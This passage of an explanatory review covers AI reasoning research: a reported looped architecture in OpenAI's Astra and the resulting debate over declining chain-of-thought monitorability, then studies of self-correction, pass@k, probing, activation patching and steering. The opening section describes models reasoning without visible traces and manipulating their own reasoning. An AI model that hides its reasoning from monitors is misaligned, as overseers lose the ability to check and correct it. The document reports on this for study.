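On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Its source was an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". The article also said that the technique makes less of a model's thinking visible, but that this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra. Both claims are graded "reported". Outsiders can't check either one without Astra's weights, and the training section of OpenAI's system card doesn't mention architecture.

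Pachocki responded within hours, writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim's publication, *Transformer*, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to this statement.

Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied looping, and several designs fit the statement. Astra could have a stack of layers as deep as GPT-4's and run it twice, as Nanbeige does with its own stack. As Raschka points out, it could equally have twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so readers can't convert the ratio into an absolute depth. The statement is evidence against a design like the one in the last row of the table above, because that design's unwritten chain would grow with every token and soon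 exceed any fixed multiple of GPT-4's.

Raschka thinks it "highly likely" that Astra uses looping, because of the report, the good results of looping in research and the factor of two. That judgement is reasonable, but only the report is direct evidence, so the claim remains "reported".

The article alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was accurate, such a design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* quotes him as saying that a lack of traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

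This is good evidence that traces are useful, but it isn't evidence about Astra's design. Greenblatt's main concern was a forecast that OpenAI or its competitors would go on to use much more of the technique. Pachocki's limit on depth answers the fear that Astra already reasons mostly without words, but not the objection, which Hashim also reports, that a company should never weaken monitoring, even slightly, to improve performance. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had called monitoring through traces potentially fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

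### Did the architecture make Astra harder to monitor?

The fall in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is documented, and OpenAI's system card calls it "substantial". The dispute is over its cause.

Raschka argues that the shorter traces behind much of the decline need not be the result of looping. More capable models often write less because they have fewer mistakes to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret because it uses fewer tokens.

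The comparison with Luna shows that traces can get shorter without looping, but looping may still have affected Astra's traces. Length also does not fully explain the gap, which remained in longer traces in two of OpenAI's test environments.

OpenAI's staff deny that the architecture caused the decline in monitorability. Pachocki wrote that monitorability was declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the decline a byproduct of more intelligent models, not of "architecture changes". In *An Alien Mind*, published a few days later, Pachocki gave three reasons for it: models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter even without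 written reasoning.

Two months later, OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-wrote, found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning that isn't written down. OpenAI's summary doesn't name the changes or say whether Astra has them. The two positions are compatible if Astra doesn't use those changes or uses them too lightly to matter, or if monitorability would have declined anyway and the architecture made the decline somewhat worse. Pachocki's phrase "not contingent on" is consistent with the last possibility, but Korbak's denial, as Gizmodo reports it, is less so.

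Intelligence and architecture are also hard to separate as causes. If *SMELT* is right, looping lets a network predict text better for the same training computation. Better prediction means lower perplexity, which OpenAI's study links to more reasoning without a trace. Looping could therefore make a model harder to monitor by making it more capable.

Astra's no-trace results fit this possibility but don't prove it. In *Beyond Parameters*, looping helped with multistep problems but not with memorization. Similarly, Astra improved far more on causal reasoning and chains of lookups than on crosswords, which depend heavily on recall. But better training data could also produce this pattern, and the small gain on Sudoku doesn't fit the pattern well.

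The evidence better supports OpenAI's view on the part of the decline that involves control over the trace. OpenAI's November study links that control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, neither of which requires a looped network. The trend also extends beyond one model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

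The claim that architecture was not the main cause is therefore plausible, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it. The November study makes it harder to accept the stronger claim that architecture played no part. A direct test would be to train a looped model and a non-looped one on the same data with the same amount of computation, then run the monitorability tests on both. *SMELT* shows how to build such a pair, but it compared how well the models predicted text, not how easy they were to monitor.

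## Comparing models before and after training to see where revision comes from

Reasoning models revise their work far more than the base models they come from, and people usually credit reinforcement learning for this. That training may have created planning and self-correction, or it may have taught the model to use abilities it already had from pretraining. To find out which, researchers give the same questions to the base model, to checkpoints (copies saved during training) and to the final model.

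In one trace, a model counts 53 numbers, then notes that it counted some twice and corrects the total to 47. If the base model makes this correction in 2 of 100 traces and the final model in 60, training made an existing behaviour more common. If the base model never makes it in thousands of traces, training probably added it, and the checkpoints show at which stage.

The choice of prompt can distort the comparison, because a base model may not treat the text as a question to answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, but none of it when given the instructions DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Training that began with those instructions would seem to create mathematical ability from nothing, although much of the gain would come from learning the format.

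Sampling temperature can also affect how often a model writes "wait". Kou and colleagues found that the final checkpoint of one Olmo 3 training run wrote it about 12 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6.

### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek reported that during reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate, and the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes a passage in which the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". R1-Zero had no imitation stage, so reinforcement learning seemed to be the only possible source of this habit of reconsidering.

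Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 mathematics questions. The base model already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including the words "Aha" and "wait". Partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

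The way GRPO weights tokens also helps explain the growth in length. GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, then divides it by the number of tokens. If a wrong trace has an advantage of −1, each token counts for −0.01 in a trace of 100 tokens and −0.001 in a trace of 1,000. The algorithm therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the one by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers no longer became steadily longer.

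These findings rule out the simplest explanation, that a model that never reflected suddenly learned to do so. Reinforcement learning may still have improved how the model uses reflection. Hu and colleagues describe studies that divide this training into two phases. Answers first get shorter while the model picks up basic skills, then get longer as it slowly learns to link those skills into a plan. In this account, the aha moment comes in the second phase.

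### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues followed the word through many more models and grouped them by how their developers had trained them.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Imitation of reasoning traces, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
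| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row gained a median of 42.9 percentage points in accuracy, and almost all of them did so without writing "wait". One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, rose from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens.

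The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to write "Wait", using 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with the word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and it no longer wrote the word. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model a great deal without "Wait", its best-known sign of reflection.

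However, a model can revise without that word. *Understanding Aha Moments* describes a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never in R1's chatty tone. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from Olmo 3's base model and from the version trained with reinforcement learning alone. After adjusting for how they had picked the sentences, they estimated that the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning made revision more common in that model, though the sample is small. When a language model labelled the same sentences, its labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, so a claim about how training changes revision can depend entirely on who or what labels the sentences.

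### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

If reinforcement learning builds on habits a model already has, models with different habits should gain different amounts from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looking for four behaviours in models playing the arithmetic game Countdown.

| Behaviour | What the model might write |
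|---|---|
| Verification | "25 × 3 is 75, which is too high" |
| Backtracking | "Multiplying won't work, so I'll try subtracting" |
| Setting subgoals | "First I need to make 8" |
| Working backwards | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8 and a 4" |

"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target much more often than Llama. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just tried one combination after another, so a drop in written checks need not mean that a model searches less.

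To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to show specific behaviours.

| Examples used to prime Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions with the behaviours | About as good as Qwen |
| Wrong solutions with the behaviours | The same as with correct solutions |
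| Empty traces, or placeholder text of equal length | About 30% to 35%, no better than without priming |

Writing more tokens was not enough to help Llama, since examples filled with placeholder text didn't improve its results. It also didn't need to copy right answers, because it improved even when the solutions in its examples were wrong. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only amplify a behaviour that already appears in successful attempts.

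Priming used examples from the same game, so the researchers repeated the test with general mathematical text. They selected web documents that contained the behaviours, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. A control set made the same way from documents with few of the behaviours brought little improvement, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain.

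This is good causal evidence that a model's earlier habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning, though it comes from two small models and a game that rewards trying again. In *The Illusion of Insight*, which used different tasks, models did not change course more often with training.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

A model's accuracy on one attempt doesn't show whether it is unable to solve a problem or merely unlikely to. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Taking exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they take a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

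pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model is right in 2 of 10 attempts at a problem. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For k = 5, the 10 attempts form 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

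A model can have a higher pass@1 than another model but a lower pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 10% of the time, while the trained model solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the others. The trained model does better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base model will probably solve more of the problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
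|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

### The claim that training narrows a model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with a few attempts at mathematics, programming and questions about images, but base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

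They also compared which problems each model could solve at all. A Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. The base model could also easily predict the trained model's traces, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but this test used only two problems.

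Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's traces for 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and they found at least one trace with a valid solution for 24 of the problems.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 harder problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
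|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the narrowing on new problems came after step 150. In that period, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, which suggests that the model was overfitting to its training set. Some of the lost breadth may therefore come from training too long on too few problems. With three of the six algorithms the researchers tried, the model did not narrow, and its pass@256 on the new problems was equal to or slightly above the base model's.

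The conclusion that a trained model stays within its base model's abilities also depends on the number of attempts, because there is no sharp line between creating an ability and making a very rare one common. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will usually miss it, and training that raises the rate to 50% will look like it created a new ability. Allowing too many attempts is also a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number, even random text would contain a solution.

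### Replies from longer and guided training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems its base model could not. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Hu and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two sides, based on experiments with artificial tasks. Reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve when the model had first learned the basic skills one by one, because it could then learn to combine them, but not when the model had first imitated whole solutions.

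*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets past the limit in another way. The method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. But the teacher supplies new ways of reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce them alone. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts.

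### Lost coverage and forks in the training data

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, May 2026) traced the narrowing to the training data. The paper proposes that worked solutions often contain a choice without the reason for it. For example, a model might be asked to find x given n = 10, m = n + 12, k = m + 3, l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2. A solution that starts from n must go on to either m or l. Only l leads to x, but the solution shows that choice without explaining it. A solution that works backwards from x involves no such choice.

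The researchers trained small models to imitate forward and backward solutions. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. The models became very confident about which branch to take, whether or not it was the right one. With backward solutions, scores stayed near 100%. Adding one line to the forward solutions to explain the choice of branch also prevented the decline. The same contrast between forward and backward solutions appeared with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so neither imitation nor reinforcement learning alone explains the decline.

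The first word of a reasoning trace seems to influence whether a model reasons directly or checks and corrects itself. Nguyen and colleagues took models trained on DeepSeek's outputs and forced the first word of the trace. "Okay" tended to produce long traces with checks and backtracking, while "To" led to short, direct ones. On addition in unfamiliar number bases, the models usually reasoned directly, and making them start with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On simple factual questions, starting with "Okay" could make answers worse. When asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that began with "Okay" first produced Athens in its trace, but after long rechecking it answered Thessaloniki.

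Some of the lost solutions could be recovered. In models trained to imitate solutions to grade-school problems, the researchers varied the first word among the eight most likely, and pass@k rose without further training. A trained model may therefore still be able to solve some problems it now fails.

### A base model guided by a reasoning model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing skill directly. They grouped sentences from reasoning traces by their activations, and each group represented a behaviour such as checking or backtracking. For each behaviour, they found a direction that produced it when added to the base model's activations. The base model then wrote the solution while a reasoning model processed the text and determined which direction to add at each point.

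They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this hybrid closed. These are the October 2025 results on MATH-500.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
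| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

In the last row, the researchers steered only 12% of the tokens and changed none of the base model's weights. They conclude that pretraining gives a model most of its reasoning skills and that later training teaches it when to use them.

Their control experiments support a weaker claim. One general direction, meant to capture the overall style of reasoning traces, raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8% without any of the specific behaviours. Choosing behaviours at random gave 77.8%, and random directions gave 77.2%. Choosing the right behaviour at the right time therefore accounts for about 7 of the 21 points gained.

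The reasoning model also had some influence over which words were produced, not just when steering was applied, because the software tried several steering strengths for each steered token and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. QwQ-32B is also an uncertain example of reinforcement learning, because Kou and colleagues class it among models trained on reasoning traces. The experiment shows that a base model can do much of the reasoning when a stronger model guides it, but not that the base model can already reason and lacks only the timing.

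### What carries over to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on school and competition mathematics. The main exception is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters and already wrote reflective phrases. Pass@k results for a 7-billion-parameter model after a few hundred training steps are weak evidence about the limits of frontier models, whose developers use far more computation.

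An OpenAI model has since solved the previously open unit distance problem, so it can't have copied a finished solution from its pretraining data. This counts against interpreting Yue and colleagues to mean that training only retrieves what people have already written. It doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning created the ability, because nobody outside OpenAI can sample the base model thousands of times on the same problem.

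Newer base models also make it harder to tell where revision comes from. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write "wait" about one to two times per thousand tokens. A base model that reflects may have learned to do so from the traces of an earlier reasoning model trained partly with reinforcement learning.

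## Reading and steering self-correction in a model's internal states

Comparing a model before and after training can show when revision became common, but not what inside the network leads to a particular revision. In the counting trace from earlier sections, a model adds 33 and 20, writes 53, and then writes that it counted some numbers twice. With an open-weight model, an investigator can check whether the activations at "53" already indicate that the total is wrong, and whether altering them changes what the model writes next.

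People often run together three claims about such activations.

| Claim | In the counting trace | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations at "53" differ from those at a correct total | A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can tell them apart on new problems |
| The information is used | Later computation responds to that difference | Altering the activations makes a correction more or less likely |
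| The information is the normal cause | It is what leads to the correction in unedited traces | Removing it from ordinary traces stops the corrections, and its natural variation predicts them |

A probe can find information that no later layer uses. Altering activations can also force a behaviour through a mechanism that the model rarely or never uses on its own.

### How to train a probe

1. Choose the steps to study, such as every sentence in which the model states a total, and record the activation of the last token at one layer.
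2. Label each step, for example 1 if the total is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation.
4. Test it on new problems. All the steps from one problem must stay on the same side of the split, because activations from the same trace resemble each other.
5. Run a control task, which measures how well the probe can learn labels that mean nothing.

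The classifier learns a weight for each number in the activation h, and a constant b:

probability that the total is right = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, the weights were 1.5 and −1, and b was −1, the sum would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the probability would be about 0.73. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

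Control tasks come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recognize parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and then gave every distinct word a random part of speech and trained the probes again. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5 points. The second probe could memorize arbitrary labels so well that its high score on the real task was weak evidence about the activations. For the counting problem, a control could randomly label each distinct total right or wrong, so that every 53 is labeled right and every 47 wrong, for example.

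*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, recommends the same check. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the check's assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Each label is assigned to a particular word, so an activation that identifies the word already gives the probe much of what it needs.

A control task also won't detect whether a probe has learned to recognize hard problems. Most answers to hard problems are wrong, so such a probe could predict errors on new problems without using any information about the answer. To rule this out, an investigator has to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

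### Do activations show whether an answer is right?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models. They split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used another model to extract the answer from each chunk and label it right or wrong. The probes predicted this label from the last-layer activation at the chunk's final token. They allowed the probes an extra layer, but a linear probe often did as well.

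The table gives the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competitions) | AIME (harder competitions) | KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on one of the two easier sets of mathematics problems worked well on the other, but a probe trained on grade-school problems performed close to chance on logic problems. On AIME, the probabilities given by probes trained on other problems were off from the actual success rate by 0.25 to 0.31 on average.

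A probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. On MATH, its accuracy peaked at 79% and was 10 points lower halfway through a chunk. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning early, stopping the model at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above 0.85. This saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

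The researchers concluded that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that a probe can find a good place to stop, but they never altered the information to see whether the model's decision to continue depended on it.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, make the same objection and add others. By the last layer, the network has finished nearly all its computation for the next token, so that layer is a poor place to look for causes. MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorized answers. The early-stopping test capped traces at 10,000 tokens. When Nwadike and colleagues reproduced the set-up on AIME 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter model, 56.7% of traces ran past that limit.

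### Recovering answers after the written reasoning failed

Another way to find out what an activation contains is activation patching, which means copying the activation into a different run of the model. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (April 2026) gave a model each GSM8K problem twice, once with instructions to reason step by step and once with instructions to give only the answer. They recorded an activation from the first run, replaced the last activation of the answer-only prompt with it, and let the model continue.

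| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy with written steps | Problems that at least one patch solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

With the patches, the models solved nearly all the problems on which the written steps had led to a wrong answer. Both were ordinary instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models.

The last column resembles a pass@k score with a very large k. The researchers tried every token of the trace at about half of the layers, or thousands of patches per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any patch worked. When the written reasoning had failed, the median share of patches that worked was 8.1%. As a control, they took patches that had worked in Llama and replaced the activations with random ones of the same size. Of these, 20.7% still gave the right answer. So the content of the activation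 matters, but with thousands of attempts, random activations might also solve many problems at least once.

It is also unclear whether the activations contained solutions. Patches that led Llama to write out full working succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led straight to an answer. Activations from the first quarter of the trace, before most of the calculation, worked best, and those from verbs worked much better than those from numbers in a calculation. One explanation is that many patches carried over the instruction to reason step by step, and the model then solved the problem afresh. That would show that a model that failed once could succeed from a nearby starting point, but not that it had the answer and wrote down a different one.

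A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), extended the work to 25 tasks. Linear probes predicted which activations would produce the right answer when patched, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The researchers then averaged the successful activations for each question, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written steps, and it needed about 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

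Sorting each question's activations required the correct answer to that question, so the direction may simply contain that answer. An average direction for a whole task, which can't contain the answer to any one question, left Llama at 46% and made Qwen slightly worse.

### How to steer a model

Steering tests whether the model responds to a difference that a probe or an average has picked out.

1. Collect activations from steps with the behaviour, such as backtracking, and from steps without it.
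2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v.
3. While the model writes a new trace, add a multiple of v to its activations at one layer.
4. Measure how often the behaviour occurs with several positive and negative multiples.
5. Measure the side effects, including accuracy, length and garbled text, and repeat the test with random directions of the same size.

In symbols,

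v = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

new h = h + α · v.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1) with backtracking and (1, 0) without. Then v is (2, 1), and steering with α = 0.5 turns an activation of (0, 2) into (1, 2.5). A negative α should make backtracking rarer. Many researchers subtract the average of all activations instead of the average without the behaviour, which gives a similar direction if the behaviour is rare.

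### Directions for backtracking and uncertainty

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. GPT-4o labelled the steps in traces from 500 tasks, and the researchers averaged the activations for each behaviour, including the token just before it began. On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Directions for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. The researchers later used similar directions in their hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model.

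The directions for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, which fits the fact that models often express uncertainty before they change approach. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled steps. They also measured how much of the text showed each behaviour but did not test whether the extra backtracking corrected any mistakes.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the direction for backtracking exists before a model learns to reason. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write traces, then ran that model and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same text. They took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. A direction computed from these activations can't just reflect the word "wait", because the model hasn't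 written it yet.

| Direction taken from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two directions were also similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The base model therefore already represents something that is different just before a backtrack, and the reasoning model seems to have learned to respond to it during training. This result comes from only one pair of models, but it fits the evidence that training builds on what a base model already has. What the direction represents is unknown. At the layer where it worked best, the base model's version didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait".

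Measuring backtracking mainly by the words "wait" and "hmm" weakens the result, since a model can write either without revising anything. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but the backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect.

The direction also failed as a probe. It was active throughout ordinary traces, including where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that they found only one component of a mostly unknown mechanism. Their experiment is good evidence that the reasoning model can use this information, but it is also evidence against the direction being the normal cause of backtracking.

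Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached a different conclusion about the base model. They studied the same reasoning model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 65,536. They picked out by hand 46 directions that were active during uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and they report that these directions exist only after training on reasoning. Both results can be true if the base model represents something general that training later splits into more specialized directions.

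Their abstract makes the effect of steering sound more consistent than it was. It reports a 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 and traces 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different steering directions. The direction that gained 2.2 points lengthened traces by about 5%, and the one that lengthened them by 20.5% gained 0.8 points. On AIME, the best direction raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30, while slightly shortening the traces.

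### Confidence and the decision to stop

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and keeps checking it. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (November 2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues counted how often three models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer during about 9,400 traces. Around 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average across all traces. The single-answer traces averaged between five and nine proposals, depending on the model.

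The researchers suspected that a model stops when it is confident enough. After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probabilities the model gave to the digits. They split the proposals into high and low confidence and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a confidence direction. They then steered the model along this direction right after a proposal and measured the chance that its next word would be "wait", "but" or a similar word.

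| Model | Change when they subtracted confidence | Change when they added confidence | Correlation with stopping, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36 points | −22 points | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +42 points | −22 points | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 points | −34 points | 0.00 |

The researchers built the confidence direction from the model's reports of its own confidence, but it steered backtracking about as well as a direction built specifically to separate final proposals from earlier ones. This second direction, for stopping, moved reported confidence by only about half a point on the ten-point scale. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Rewriting a proposal in more confident language had little effect on the chance of backtracking, so the confidence direction doesn't just track the tone of the text.

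The effects lasted beyond the next word. When the researchers kept adding confidence after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained about four fewer proposals. Subtracting confidence made it 2,511 tokens longer, with nearly five more proposals. Adding a little confidence from the start shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but it reduced Olmo's accuracy on AIME from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model committed too early to a poor approach. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the accuracy loss but also lost much of the reduction in length.

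The last column of the table is relevant to the third claim. In unedited traces from Olmo and Qwen, the models were more likely to stop when their activations pointed further in the confidence direction. R1-Distill-Qwen showed no such relationship, although steering worked just as well on it. The direction predicted the chance of a backtracking word in all three models, so it may still play some part in R1-Distill-Qwen. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't guarantee that models naturally use the direction to this extent. They also saw models stop without sounding confident, after remarking on how much time they had already spent.

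### When correctness can be read but not steered

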